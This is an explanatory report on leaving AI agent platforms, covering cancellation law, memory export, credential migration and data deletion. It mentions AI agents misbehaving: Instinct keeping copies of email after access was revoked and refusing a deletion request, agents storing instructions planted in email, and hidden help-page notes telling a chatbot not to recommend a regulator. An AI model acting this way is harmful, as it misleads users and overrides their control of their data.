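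This makes obstruction harder to measure. An investigator who counts six clicks to cancel Prime can expect the next customer to need the same six. But a conversation with an agent differs each time, and an investigator's new account lacks six months of memory for the agent to draw on. De Freitas and colleagues offer a better starting point because they collected hundreds of replies and reported how often tactics appeared. To study agents this way, investigators would also need test accounts with a realistic history.

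Users can avoid arguing about the cancellation by cancelling on the billing page, or in the app store if they bought the plan there. If the platform accepts cancellations only by chat, users should state the request once in plain words, ask for written confirmation and keep a screenshot.

### US law since 2024

The FTC adopted its click-to-cancel rule in October 2024. The rule applied to nearly every kind of automatically renewing sale, and it required companies to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up and to offer it through the same medium. A company couldn't make people talk to a live or virtual representative, such as a chatbot, to cancel online unless they had done so when they subscribed.

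Under that condition, an agent platform that people join by texting it could have required them to text it again to leave, because they had dealt with a virtual representative from the start. The FTC had also considered restricting last-minute offers to stay, but dropped that from the final rule.

The rule's main requirements never took effect. In July 2025, days before they were due to start, the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit annulled the whole rule because the FTC hadn't published a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives, which is required when a rule will affect the economy by more than $100 million a year. The court did not find that easy cancellation was a bad requirement or beyond the FTC's powers. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains that the decision brought back the 1973 version of the rule. That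 version covers only plans like a book-of-the-month club, in which the seller ships goods unless the customer refuses them, so it doesn't apply to software subscriptions.

On 11 March 2026 the FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which requests comments before any rule is proposed. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) notes that it contained no draft text and asked whether a new rule was needed. Comments closed on 13 April. Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026) lists the possible next steps, which include taking no further action. The FTC does not appear to have proposed a rule since.

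The main federal protection is therefore the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law that the FTC used against Amazon. It applies to online sales with automatic renewal, including agent subscriptions. The seller must disclose the important terms before taking payment details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. ROSCA doesn't define "simple". Its penalties can be large, but the FTC has to bring a case first, and TV Technology's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case* reports that Amazon's was only the third ROSCA case to produce a civil penalty.

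State laws fill some of the gaps. By early 2024 about half the states had a law on automatic renewal, and California's is among the strongest. Since July 2025 California has required a company that makes an offer to stay during an online cancellation to show a "click to cancel" button alongside the offer and keep it in view. This rule would suit agents well because the agent could mention the airline claim, but the user could press the button without answering.

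New York City has adopted the principle of the annulled federal rule, that a subscription must be as easy to cancel as it was to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, 2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani, whom former FTC chair Lina Khan has advised, announced the final version of the city's rule in July 2026, and it took effect on 1 October (TechSpot, *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect*, 2026). *Why 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules Are Popping Up Across The US* (Williams, 2026) describes broad support for such laws. A company could use one cancellation process nationwide that meets the strictest of these laws, but the Wall Street Journal's treatment of its Texan customer suggests that some will build a separate one for each state.

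### Law in the EU and the UK

Since July 2022, Germany has required companies that let consumers subscribe on their websites to provide a cancellation button there. The button must lead to a page with a second button that confirms the cancellation, and the company must then send a confirmation. Sheil and colleagues report that the federation of German consumer organizations checked about 840 websites in 2022 and found no button on 349 of them (42%) and a hidden button on another 65.

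The EU's online withdrawal button only covers the period, generally 14 days, in which consumers can withdraw from a contract they made online without giving a reason. Directive 2023/2673 introduced the requirement, which has applied since 19 June 2026 through each country's own legislation. The company must provide a clearly labelled withdrawal function on the same website or app, keep it available for the whole period, and send an acknowledgement with the date and time.

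Suppose someone in Spain subscribes to an agent for €30 a month, asks for the service to begin at once and withdraws after six days. They would owe roughly €6 for those days and get €24 back. If the company had failed to tell them about the right to withdraw, they would owe nothing. The right also covers free services provided in exchange for personal data, so it can apply to an agent without a paid plan. From day 15, the customer can no longer use the EU button and depends on national laws such as Germany's. The EU's Digital Fairness Act is meant to address difficult cancellation more generally.

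The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 will require companies to send reminders before a free trial turns into a paid plan and at regular intervals afterwards. Customers will get a second 14-day period to change their minds when a trial ends or a long contract renews. People who signed up online will be able to cancel online, without any step that isn't reasonably necessary. The government has postponed these rules from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest, so customers should check that they are in force before relying on them. The Act's general ban on unfair commercial practices has applied since April 2025, and the Competition and Markets Authority doesn't need to go to court to fine companies that break it.

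Of these rules, only the one in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law on the largest technology companies, covers leaving a service whether or not the customer pays for it. Article 6(13) forbids companies designated as gatekeepers from setting disproportionate conditions for ending a service, and requires that people be able to leave "without undue difficulty". The first gatekeepers, including Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, have had to comply since 7 March 2024. The European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, though its first fines, in April 2025, were for breaches of other articles.

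Article 6(13) of the EU's Digital Markets Act covers few agent platforms. It applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, such as WhatsApp. Someone who uses Instinct through WhatsApp could rely on it to leave WhatsApp but not Instinct. The Commission can also designate virtual assistants, and a personal agent could plausibly qualify as one, but the first designations in 2023 included no virtual assistants. A small platform would not be covered even then, because the Act is aimed at companies with tens of millions of users.

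| Rule | Start date | Status | Use to someone leaving an agent platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCA (US) | 2010 | In force | A simple way to stop recurring charges |
| FTC click-to-cancel rule (US) | Main parts due July 2025 | Annulled; new rulemaking at an early stage | None at present |
| California renewal law | 2010, strengthened July 2025 | In force | Online cancellation, with the button in view during any offer |
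| New York City rule | 1 October 2026 | In force | Cancelling as easy as joining |
| German cancellation button | July 2022 | In force | Ends the contract online at any stage, subject to its notice period |
| EU withdrawal button | 19 June 2026 | Applies through national law | Ends the contract within the first 14 days |
| UK subscription rules | Autumn 2026 at the earliest | Postponed from spring 2026 | Reminders, a second cooling-off period and online exit |
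| DMA Article 6(13) (EU) | 7 March 2024 for the first gatekeepers | In force | Applies only if the Commission has designated the service |

### What keeps running after the charges stop

These laws deal mainly with payments and contracts. ROSCA, for example, requires a way to stop recurring charges on a card or bank account. It does not require the company to give up its tokens, stop scheduled tasks or delete the mail it has copied. The US state and city rules and the German button rule don't require these steps either. EU law goes somewhat further when a customer withdraws within 14 days. The company must generally stop using material the customer supplied or created and return it on request, and the GDPR still governs personal data. But EU law does not require the company to have Google revoke a grant.

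A company can comply with the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act and still leave the agent working after a user cancels. Suppose a user pays $20 on the first of each month and cancels on 10 June with one click. The platform sends a confirmation and never charges the card again. The paid plan continues until 30 June, and the agent goes on reading the user's mail. On 1 July the account drops to a free plan with the same connections. The agent's access ends only when the user revokes it at each connected service.

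Cancelling a subscription also doesn't stop usage-based charges. People who run OpenClaw often use an API key to pay a separate company for each request to its language model. There may be no plan to cancel, and some providers automatically top up the customer's balance when it runs low. A scheduled task that is still running will then keep adding charges. To stop them, the user has to delete the key and switch off the automatic top-up.

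The agent may also have signed the user up for other subscriptions. An agent looking for the cheapest way to read an article or ship a parcel could accept a free trial that later becomes a paid plan. Cancelling the agent does not cancel that plan, because the contract is with a different seller. ROSCA requires express informed consent, but it is unsettled whether an agent's click counts as its user's consent. The answer may depend on what the user had authorized the agent to buy. Before closing the account, the user should search the agent's activity record and their own inbox for trials, and cancel each one with its seller.

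## Moving data and agent memory to another service

Someone who has cut off an agent's access and cancelled its plan can still lose what the agent has learned about them. After a year, its memory may cover which flights they prefer, how they write to their landlord, which of their two contacts named David is the accountant and what to check every Monday. A new agent starts with none of this. If teaching it takes six hours and it then saves ten minutes a week more than the old one did, the person needs 36 weeks to recover the time spent. People may stay with an agent they distrust because moving takes effort right away, while the harm they fear may never happen.

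Companies that want new customers see losing an assistant's memory as an obstacle to switching. In March 2026, Google announced tools for bringing memories and chats into Gemini. Product manager Maryam Sanglaji wrote in the announcement, *Make the switch*, that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you can feel "daunting". Android Authority reported on the same launch that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep its memory and their chat history. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user called the old list of saved memories "a big part of why I chose to stick with ChatGPT". That user liked the product, though, and nobody appears to have measured how many people stay with an agent they distrust because of its memory.

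### What an agent holds

| What the agent holds | Examples | Can the user take it along today? |
|---|---|---|
| Data the user gave | Typed requests, uploaded files | Mostly, in an export of chats |
| Data the agent observed | Emails it fetched, pages it opened, times of use | Reliably only where it appears in a chat |
| Conclusions the agent drew | "Prefers morning flights", "may be looking for a new job" | As text, often incomplete |
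| Working set-up | Standing instructions, schedules, skills, connections | Often, if it is in files on the user's machine; less easily from a cloud agent |

European law treats data a user provides differently from conclusions an agent draws about the user, and the same sentence in an agent's memory can be either. "Prefers morning flights" is provided data if the user typed it, but a conclusion if the agent inferred it from eight bookings.

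### Exports from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a ZIP file that contains conversations in JSON (a text format that programs can read), other account data, and a viewer that opens in a browser. The file can take up to seven days to arrive. If the user requested it in ChatGPT's settings, the download link expires after 24 hours and works only while they are signed in to the same account. People who close the account before downloading the file could therefore lose the export.

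Claude's export also comes through a 24-hour link and contains conversations and account details, according to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*. It may contain memories too. Portable AI Memory's *Anthropic / Claude* lists a separate memory file in a Claude export from February 2026. Portable AI Memory is developing a shared format for AI memories, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI supports it. The project warns in *OpenAI / ChatGPT* that either company can change its files without notice.

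People can download their Gemini data through Takeout, Google's general download service, but the labels are easy to misread. Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data* explains that the "Gemini" box covers only Gems, which are customized versions of the assistant. To get their chats and uploads, people also have to select "My Activity".

Loading exported data into another service is harder than exporting it. Anthropic doesn't let people import a Claude export into a second personal Claude account. OpenAI lets people upload the conversation file to a new chat in another ChatGPT account, where the model can refer to it. But according to OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*, this doesn't recreate the old chats or transfer memories, custom instructions or settings.

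Google's importer accepts ZIP files of up to 5 GB each from ChatGPT and Claude and lists the old conversations in Gemini, where people can continue them (Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). This makes a ChatGPT export more useful in Gemini than in another ChatGPT account. Google's help page lists the importer as unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announces its UK launch, so the help page may be out of date. People in the EU have a legal right to export their chats, but they can't import them with this tool if it is still unavailable there.

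### Copying memory as text

Memory usually moves by copy and paste. Anthropic and Google each supply a prompt for getting the old assistant to write out what it remembers about the user. The user pastes the prompt into the old assistant, then pastes the answer into the new service. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives a prompt with instructions to list every entry without summarizing, in the user's own words where possible, and to state at the end whether the list is complete.

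You can ask almost any chatbot to list what it remembers about you, without the old company's cooperation. But the same language model writes both the list and the statement that nothing is missing, so that statement isn't an independent check. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail as well as saved memories. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the memory summary users can read may omit details, so the chatbot's list may omit them too.

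The new service then also chooses which memories to keep. Anthropic calls its import experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work, which make up much of what a personal agent needs. For example, if the old assistant lists 80% of 200 remembered facts and the new one keeps 80% of those, the new one ends up with 128, and the user can't easily tell which 72 are missing.

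Users should save the list as a file and read it before pasting it anywhere. They can remove health details or anything else the new company doesn't need. They should also look for instructions they never gave. An agent that reads email may have stored an instruction that a stranger planted in a message, and copying the memory would pass it to the new agent.

### Moving schedules, skills and rules

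Moving a personal agent also means moving the tasks it does on its own. This is easiest when the agent keeps its set-up in files on the user's machine. Hermes, a personal agent from Nous Research, can read the folders of OpenClaw, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. According to Nous Research's *Import from Other Agents*, Hermes shows what it will import before it changes anything.

Grok Bot keeps its set-up in the cloud and has no export button, according to Nous Research, whose Hermes agent competes with it. Hermes instead gives the user a message to paste into the Bot's chat, asking the Bot to write its own export file. If the Bot sends a digest every Monday at 8:00, Hermes recreates it with the same schedule and time zone but leaves it paused, so that the user can switch off the old one first and avoid getting two. If the Bot also drafts a reply whenever a client writes in Slack, Hermes saves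 that routine only as written instructions, so the user has to rebuild it and reconnect Slack.

Moving from Hermes to OpenClaw transfers less than moving the other way. According to OpenClaw's *Migrating from Hermes*, OpenClaw imports Hermes's memory files and skills but only archives its schedules and past sessions. OpenClaw doesn't run the archived material automatically because the two programs may make different assumptions about what is safe. This is inconvenient but sensible, since a schedule that was harmless with read-only access could do damage with broader permissions.

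Safety rules can also get lost. Hermes carries over Claude Code's rules on which terminal commands the agent may run, but not its other rules, such as those on which files it may read. It lists the omitted rules in its report as unmapped. Someone who had barred Claude Code from a folder of tax records would need to set up that protection again in Hermes.

OpenAI's *Import to Codex* offers a similar transfer for coding work, including instructions, skills, project folders and the last 30 days of chats. OpenAI advises users to review tool restrictions and permissions before relying on the result. KOCPC reported that in August OpenAI added an option to import later changes automatically from Claude Code, Claude Cowork or Cursor. This suits people who use both agents, but those leaving the old one should turn it off, or the new agent may keep importing changes from the old one's files.

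OpenAI also sells personal agents called "dots", which keep working between conversations on their own cloud computers. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) introduced them on 29 September. OpenAI's export instructions don't mention a dot's goals or permissions, so a user should copy those out by hand. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks offer a better model for moving work, because a user can share one with another ChatGPT user, who reviews the instructions, connects their own apps and runs an independent copy.

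Closing an account can also lock people out of other products. Since late September, people have been able to sign in to participating products with their ChatGPT account. They can keep access by adding another way to sign in to each product before closing the account.

### Why the new agent needs new credentials

An export should list the user's connections but not the credentials for them. Nous Research mostly follows this rule in Hermes, which never reads the credential files of Claude Code, Codex or Cursor and rejects a Grok Bot export that appears to contain keys.

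OpenClaw is an exception. Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw* shows that a user who runs the import by hand has to add a separate option to copy API keys. But if someone installing Hermes for the first time accepts its offer to import from OpenClaw, the set-up program adds that option automatically. OpenClaw asks before importing credentials from Hermes, with "yes" already selected. These defaults get the new agent working sooner, but they are poor for someone leaving because of a security problem. If a malicious skill had copied the OpenClaw key file, the stolen keys would still work, and the user would now depend on them in Hermes.

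Users also can't cut off only one of two agents that share a key. Copying a login can fail because many services replace a refresh token each time an app uses it. If Hermes and OpenClaw hold the same token and Hermes renews first, OpenClaw is left with an old one. Some services treat an attempt to use the old token as a sign of theft and cancel the login for both. OpenClaw therefore tells users to sign in again in one of the agents before running both.

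A token that a service issued to one company's app is normally useless to another company, because the service checks which app is using it. Creating new credentials takes a few minutes per service and lets the user grant less access than before. For example, the new agent might get permission to read the calendar but not to send mail.

### GDPR Article 20

Article 20 of the GDPR, the right to data portability, lets people receive the personal data they have provided to a company in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and pass it to another company. They can also have the first company send it directly where this is technically feasible. The company normally has one month to respond, with up to two more for complex requests.

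The right to data portability in Article 20 of the GDPR applies to a consumer agent platform that serves people in the EU when it processes their data by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. Most of what an agent does for its user should meet that test. The right does not cover data that the platform uses on the basis of its own legitimate interests, perhaps to improve its models.

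The EU right to data portability covers personal data that the user "provided" to a company. In 2017, the EU's data protection regulators interpreted this to include data the company observes, such as activity logs or the heart rate recorded by a fitness tracker, but not what it infers from that data. For an agent's memory, this covers a typed preference for morning flights and the user's booking history, but not the agent's conclusions from those bookings. The user can still ask for those conclusions under Article 15, the right of access, but the company doesn't have to supply them in a format that another agent can load.

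The line between provided and inferred data made more sense when companies were inferring credit scores or advertising profiles for their own use. A personal agent draws conclusions about its user to work for that user, and those conclusions may take the longest to rebuild. A platform could export the whole memory, which would be easier than separating what the user typed from what the agent inferred.

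Article 20 also doesn't require the new company to import anything, and according to the GDPR's recitals, companies need not maintain compatible systems. In practice, an export's usefulness depends on whether the new company has built an importer, as Google has for chats.

### The Digital Markets Act, the Data Act and Utah's law

Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act gives people in the EU a stronger right against gatekeepers. A gatekeeper must give users free, continuous, real-time access to the data they provide and the data their activity generates, and must give the same access to another company the user authorizes. But, like the Act's rule on ending a service, Article 6(9) would cover Muse only if the European Commission designated Muse. For now, it is more useful for supplying a new agent with data than for leaving an old one. For example, someone could authorize the new agent's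 maker to receive their YouTube history from Google.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, has rules on switching between cloud services that could give agent users further rights. A provider can require at most two months' notice and must normally complete the switch within 30 days after that. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve data before the provider erases it. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for switching. Customers can take the data they put in, the service's output and data that their use helped to generate, except for trade secrets and material protected by intellectual property rights. On a natural reading, that includes an agent's notes about its user, even the inferred ones.

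It is unsettled whether a consumer agent platform counts as a cloud service under the Data Act. The definition requires on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources that can grow or shrink with use. Software delivered over the internet can qualify, and the customer can be a private individual. There is a good argument that Muse fits the definition as written, because each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. That argument does not apply to OpenClaw running on a home computer. A platform could also argue that its memory files reveal trade secrets.

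In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the switching rules for custom-made services and smaller providers, but only for contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025. The proposal would not reduce the switching rights of someone who signs up for a standard agent now.

Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025 and effective from 1 July 2026, requires social media companies to let users move their personal data, including their connections to other users, and to support open protocols so that services can work together. As passed, it doesn't cover agent platforms, because an agent that works privately for one person isn't a social network. The Act might help someone move their posts and contacts out of Facebook, but it wouldn't help them move the memory Muse has stored about them.

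| Law | Whom it binds | What people can take | Does it cover a consumer agent platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 20 | Companies that handle the data of people in the EU | Data they provided, including observed data | Yes, where it relies on consent or a contract |
| DMA Article 6(9) | Gatekeepers, for designated services | Provided data and data from their activity, continuously | Only if the Commission designates it |
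| EU Data Act | Cloud service providers | Inputs, outputs and data their use generates | Possibly, if it runs in the cloud |
| Utah Digital Choice Act | Social media companies | Personal data and connections to other users | No, as passed |

### Whether portability leads people to switch

There is little evidence that portability rights lead people to change services. Most research on Article 20 of the GDPR has tested whether moving is possible. Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson, in *The Right to Data Portability in Practice* (2019), sent 230 requests to companies and received files in many formats, some of which did not meet the GDPR's requirements. In *Data Portability between Online Services* (2021), Emmanuel Syrmoudis and colleagues examined 182 online services and found that the most popular ones offered fuller exports and more ways to import data than smaller competitors did. This doesn't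 show that anyone moved, but it is consistent with the behavior of the AI companies, whose importers help them attract each other's customers.

UK banking comes closer to a test. Since 2013, a free service has moved customers' regular payments to a new bank within seven working days and redirected payments sent to the old account. But the UK competition authority reported in 2016 that only about 3% of personal customers changed banks in a year. Easy switching evidently isn't enough when people see little difference between banks. Someone who distrusts an agent already has a reason to leave, so the lack of a usable export could matter more to them.

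Portability can also help people who stay, because a company that could lose customers has to treat them better. The economist Brian Viard, in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (2007), found that AT&T reduced its margins on toll-free services once US businesses could take their 800 numbers to another carrier. But unlike a phone number, an agent's memory arrives incomplete and may work differently in the new product. AI companies don't appear to have published figures on how many people import a memory and then stop using the old service, which would be the most direct evidence.

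### Risks in an export

An export can expose other people's messages. OpenAI says that disconnecting an app doesn't delete past conversations that used its content, so a ChatGPT export can contain emails from friends that ChatGPT once quoted. If the user loads that export into Gemini, Google saves the chats in the user's activity and uses them to improve its services, including by training AI models, without the friends' consent.

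When a user's records include other people's data, that is a reason to limit what the receiving company may do with them, rather than to refuse users their own records. Article 20 of the GDPR says that the right to data portability must not harm the rights of others, and the EU regulators' guidance says that a new provider should not use third parties' data for its own purposes. Users can help by importing only the chats they need and, where the service allows it, turning off training before they import them.

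Exports can also help thieves, since someone who takes over an account could collect years of conversations with one request. In 2019 James Pavur, a doctoral student at Oxford, tested a related weakness by requesting his fiancée's data, with her consent, from about 150 organizations. About a quarter of those that held data on her sent it without properly checking who was asking. OpenAI requires the person downloading an export to be signed in to the same account, which stops someone who has only the link but not a thief who is already signed in. A platform could ask for the password or a second login factor again, notify the owner as soon as someone requests an export, and allow time to cancel it. Stricter measures could make it harder for users to leave.

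The copy-and-paste method has none of these safeguards. Anyone who finds a chatbot open on an unlocked laptop can paste in the prompt and, within a minute or so, read what the assistant remembers. Making official exports harder to get would do little to prevent this.

Moving data also leaves the old copy in place. Google warns that downloading Gemini activity doesn't delete it from its servers, and OpenAI's import tool leaves the old agent's set-up unchanged. The old service can also keep using its copy, as Instinct did with Claire Vo's email after Vo disconnected Google. After a move, two companies hold the user's data until the old one deletes its copy. The file in the user's downloads folder is a third copy, which the user has to protect or delete.

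## Getting the platform's copies deleted

The old platform keeps most of its copies of a user's mail, files and messages on its own servers, so deleting them depends on the controls it offers and how it responds to requests to erase them.

### Claire Vo's afternoon summary

In August 2026 Claire Vo, host of the podcast *How I AI*, disconnected Instinct from her Google account at 11 AM. At 2 PM Instinct sent her a summary of her inbox, according to Zeeb's *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)*. Vo confirmed that the connection was off. Norton's *Is Instinct safe to use?* quotes her conclusion that the agent had been "keeping copies of emails in my inbox in its own records".

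The last email in those records dated from before she disconnected. An agent that could still read a busy inbox would probably have picked up something newer in three hours, so the evidence points to stored copies. The AI Incident Database also does not treat the case as confirmed continued access to Gmail. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, wrongly states that Instinct still accessed inboxes after users revoked access. Someone who believed it would go back to Google's settings, where there was nothing left to remove.

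The agent told Vo that it stored the emails in plain text for later searches, according to Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox*. A language model may not know how its maker stores data, so that explanation is weak evidence by itself. Her data export is better evidence, because she found the full text of her messages in it.

Vo couldn't delete the stored records at first. Peter Yang, a product designer, asked Instinct to delete his Gmail records, but it would not. He later reported that the team had added a tool to the settings for deleting external data. Zeeb's employer and Norton sell rival assistants, and Captain Compliance sells privacy services, but the facts here come from Vo's and Yang's posts.

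The new tool did not change what happens by default. Under the terms that Norton quotes from 2 September, Instinct may keep using the data it has indexed from a disconnected service until the user follows its instructions to request deletion. By contrast, Mistral AI, a French AI company, schedules indexed data for deletion when an administrator disconnects a knowledge connector in its assistant. Anyone who reconnects it has to build the index again. A platform worried about accidental disconnections could wait a few days before deleting the data.

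### Instinct's licence and its revised policy

According to screenshots that early testers circulated, the perpetual licence in Instinct's terms was also "irrevocable" and let the company store, reproduce, modify and train models on users' material. Zeeb adds that Instinct could transfer the licence and sub-license the material to others. Such a licence lets a company use data but doesn't require it to keep the data, and a contract generally can't override a statutory right to deletion. Where no such right applies, users have little besides the contract to rely on.

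Noah Shinn, Instinct's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that the team was working on users' security concerns, according to SiliconANGLE's *Consumer-focused AI assistant startup Instinct reportedly raising $250M* (2026). Instinct last revised its *Privacy Policy* (2026) that same week, on 26 August. It is unclear whether Instinct has changed the licence, which is in the separate terms of service.

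Under the revised policy, users can opt out of model training, but only on a "go-forward" basis. Instinct may keep using models it has already trained on their information, and may still train on material flagged for safety review. If someone joined on 1 August and opted out on 1 September, it's unclear whether "go-forward" protects only messages collected after 1 September or also keeps the August messages out of later training.

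Instinct doesn't train on data it receives directly from Google Workspace. Because that exclusion depends on how Instinct received the data, it might not cover the same email if the agent saw it in a screen capture. Zeeb found no equivalent exclusion for Microsoft accounts, messaging apps or screen captures.

The policy directs users to delete their Instinct account if they want Instinct to delete the Google data it has already collected. Its section on Google doesn't mention the separate tool Yang described. Someone who is leaving should use that tool first, while they can still sign in and check the result, and then delete the account.

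### Moltbook's missing delete button

Moltbook is a social network meant for AI agents, many of them running on OpenClaw. In early 2026, OX Security's *The hottest website on the internet is violating privacy at scale* reported that nobody could delete a Moltbook account. The privacy policy promised deletion, but the site had no button for it and no command that an agent could send. OX wrote to the address the policy gave for privacy questions and found that it didn't exist.

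Owners verified their agents on Moltbook by linking an X account, and Moltbook also collected IP addresses and browsing information. Anyone who stole the database could connect a person's agent to their home network and public identity. Uninstalling OpenClaw and deleting the files it tends to leave behind would not remove this data from Moltbook.

OX also estimated that 99% of Moltbook's 1.6 million users were fake, which would leave about 16,000 real ones. The harm would then be smaller than the headline figure suggests, but the real users would be no better off.

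Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has added a way to delete an account. Meta has working channels for privacy requests, so an owner who got no answer from Moltbook can write to Meta.

### Where one email ends up

Deleting an email from an agent platform is hard because the platform usually has more than one copy. For example, a clinic might email a patient, Ana, her test results and the details of a follow-up appointment on 12 March. Her agent reads the email and includes it in her morning digest.

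| Copy | How it came about | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | The platform copied the email's text so the agent could find it later | Deleting the connected service's data |
| Agent memory | The agent noted "Ana sees a cardiologist on 12 March" | Deleting the note |
| Conversation | The digest quoted the results | Deleting the conversation |
| Logs | The software recorded the request that fetched the email, perhaps with its text | Usually expiry after a set time |
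| Backups | The platform copied its databases overnight | Overwriting on the backup schedule |
| Subcontractors | The company that hosts the language model received the text | That company's own schedule and its contract with the platform |
| Trained models | The platform used the conversation for training | Usually nothing short of retraining |

An index can keep text from your accounts even after a developer properly deletes the connection that supplied it. KBY Technologies' *Deleting a SharePoint Data Source From a Bedrock Knowledge Base* describes this on Amazon Bedrock, a service that many companies use to build AI products. Each data source has a deletion policy, and if it is set to "retain", removing the source deletes the connector but leaves the text in the index. To delete the text too, the developer has to change the policy to "delete" before removing the source.

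Deleting the text may not be enough either. To search by meaning, the platform turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. John Morris and colleagues, in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), reconstructed 92% of short passages word for word from the embeddings alone. If a platform deletes Ana's email but keeps its embedding, the email may still be recoverable.

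Memory notes are hard to find. The note about the cardiologist doesn't contain the email or the clinic's address, so a program that searches for the clinic's messages will miss it. The platform can delete the note along with the email only if it recorded the note's source when the agent wrote it.

Backups can undo a deletion. If Ana deletes everything on 1 June, and a fault on 5 June makes the platform restore its database from a 31 May backup, her data comes back. One solution is for the platform to keep a list of deletions and repeat them after every restoration. Another is to encrypt each user's data with its own key and destroy the key when they leave, which immediately makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. This doesn't affect data stored outside the encryption, such as text the platform sent to a subcontractor.

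Even large companies may fail to delete every copy of a user's data. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a US government case about Alexa, its voice assistant. The Federal Trade Commission had alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's voice recordings, it kept written transcripts of them in some of its databases.

### How long the platforms keep data

| Company | Data | Stated period | Date |
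|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deleted ChatGPT chats and accounts | Deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Chats with Claude on consumer plans | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | August 2025 |
| Google | Gemini chats | 72 hours with activity saving off; up to three years after deletion for chats that human reviewers have seen | October 2026 |
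| Instinct | Indexed data from a disconnected service | Until the user requests deletion | September 2026 |

These figures come from OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the terms that Norton quotes, and, for Google, Jackson's *Google Left AI Surveillance Switched On in Your Gmail* (2026). Jackson is a lawyer summarizing Google's rules, so readers should check the Google row against Google's own page.

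The retention periods start at different moments, so they can't be compared directly. OpenAI's 30 days begin when the user deletes something. Anthropic's five years apply to chats the user hasn't deleted, and the company doesn't use deleted chats for future training. If someone deleted all their ChatGPT and Gemini data on 1 December 2026, most of the ChatGPT data should be gone by 31 December, but a Gemini chat that a reviewer had read could remain until late 2029.

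Google separates reviewed chats from the user's account before keeping them. This gives some protection, but Google may then be unable to find a chat if the user asks for it. The text can still identify the user, because people often tell an agent their names, addresses and doctors' names.

Most of these periods cover chats, but an agent also produces other records. When OpenAI launched Operator, an early agent that used a web browser, in January 2025, it said it might keep deleted chats and screenshots for up to 90 days, three times the limit for ordinary ChatGPT chats. OpenAI has separate controls for ChatGPT's memory, so deleting a chat may not delete what ChatGPT learned from it. Anthropic deletes its access tokens for a connected service when the user disconnects it, but an email that Claude quoted in a conversation is a separate record.

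AI developers commonly keep user data for a long time. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford, compared the privacy policies of six US developers. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely.

### Finding the way to delete

For *Understanding Account Deletion and Relevant Dark Patterns on Social Media* (2022), Brennan Schaffner, Neha Lingareddy and Marshini Chetty opened accounts on 20 social media platforms, tried to delete them, and surveyed 200 users about their own attempts. The process varied widely between platforms, and sometimes between a platform's website and its app. Many platforms used dark patterns. People often confuse deactivating an account, which hides it but keeps the data, with deleting it.

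Zhiping Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 users and analyzed real ChatGPT conversations for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), and found a similar problem with chatbots. The obvious setting for keeping chats out of OpenAI's training then also switched off the chat history. Users could opt out and keep their history, but that option was much harder to find. OpenAI has since separated the two settings. Neither study covers agents that hold credentials for other accounts, where users have more places to look and more to lose by choosing the wrong option.

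Since June 2022, Apple has required any app that lets people create an account to let them start deleting it inside the app. Offering only deactivation doesn't satisfy the rule. Google has a similar rule for Android apps and also requires a web link for requesting deletion, which helps people who have already uninstalled the app. These rules cover an agent's phone app, but not a service that runs entirely by text message.

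People who can't sign in to their OpenAI account can request deletion through the company's privacy portal. OpenAI checks the request against the email address or phone number on the account. If the user has lost access to both, support staff can review who owns the account.

### WhatsApp's notes to its chatbot

WhatsApp users can delete an account only in the app, on their main phone, with a working number. If they can't do this, for example because they have lost the phone, WhatsApp removes the account 30 days after deactivation, or generally after 120 days without use (365 in the United States).

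In October 2026 Dan Saltman, the founder of Redact, a company that sells deletion tools, found hidden text on WhatsApp's help pages. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes 102 hidden blocks on 80 of the 545 pages. Most were harmless, such as one about app store refunds described in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (Cornelißen, 2026).

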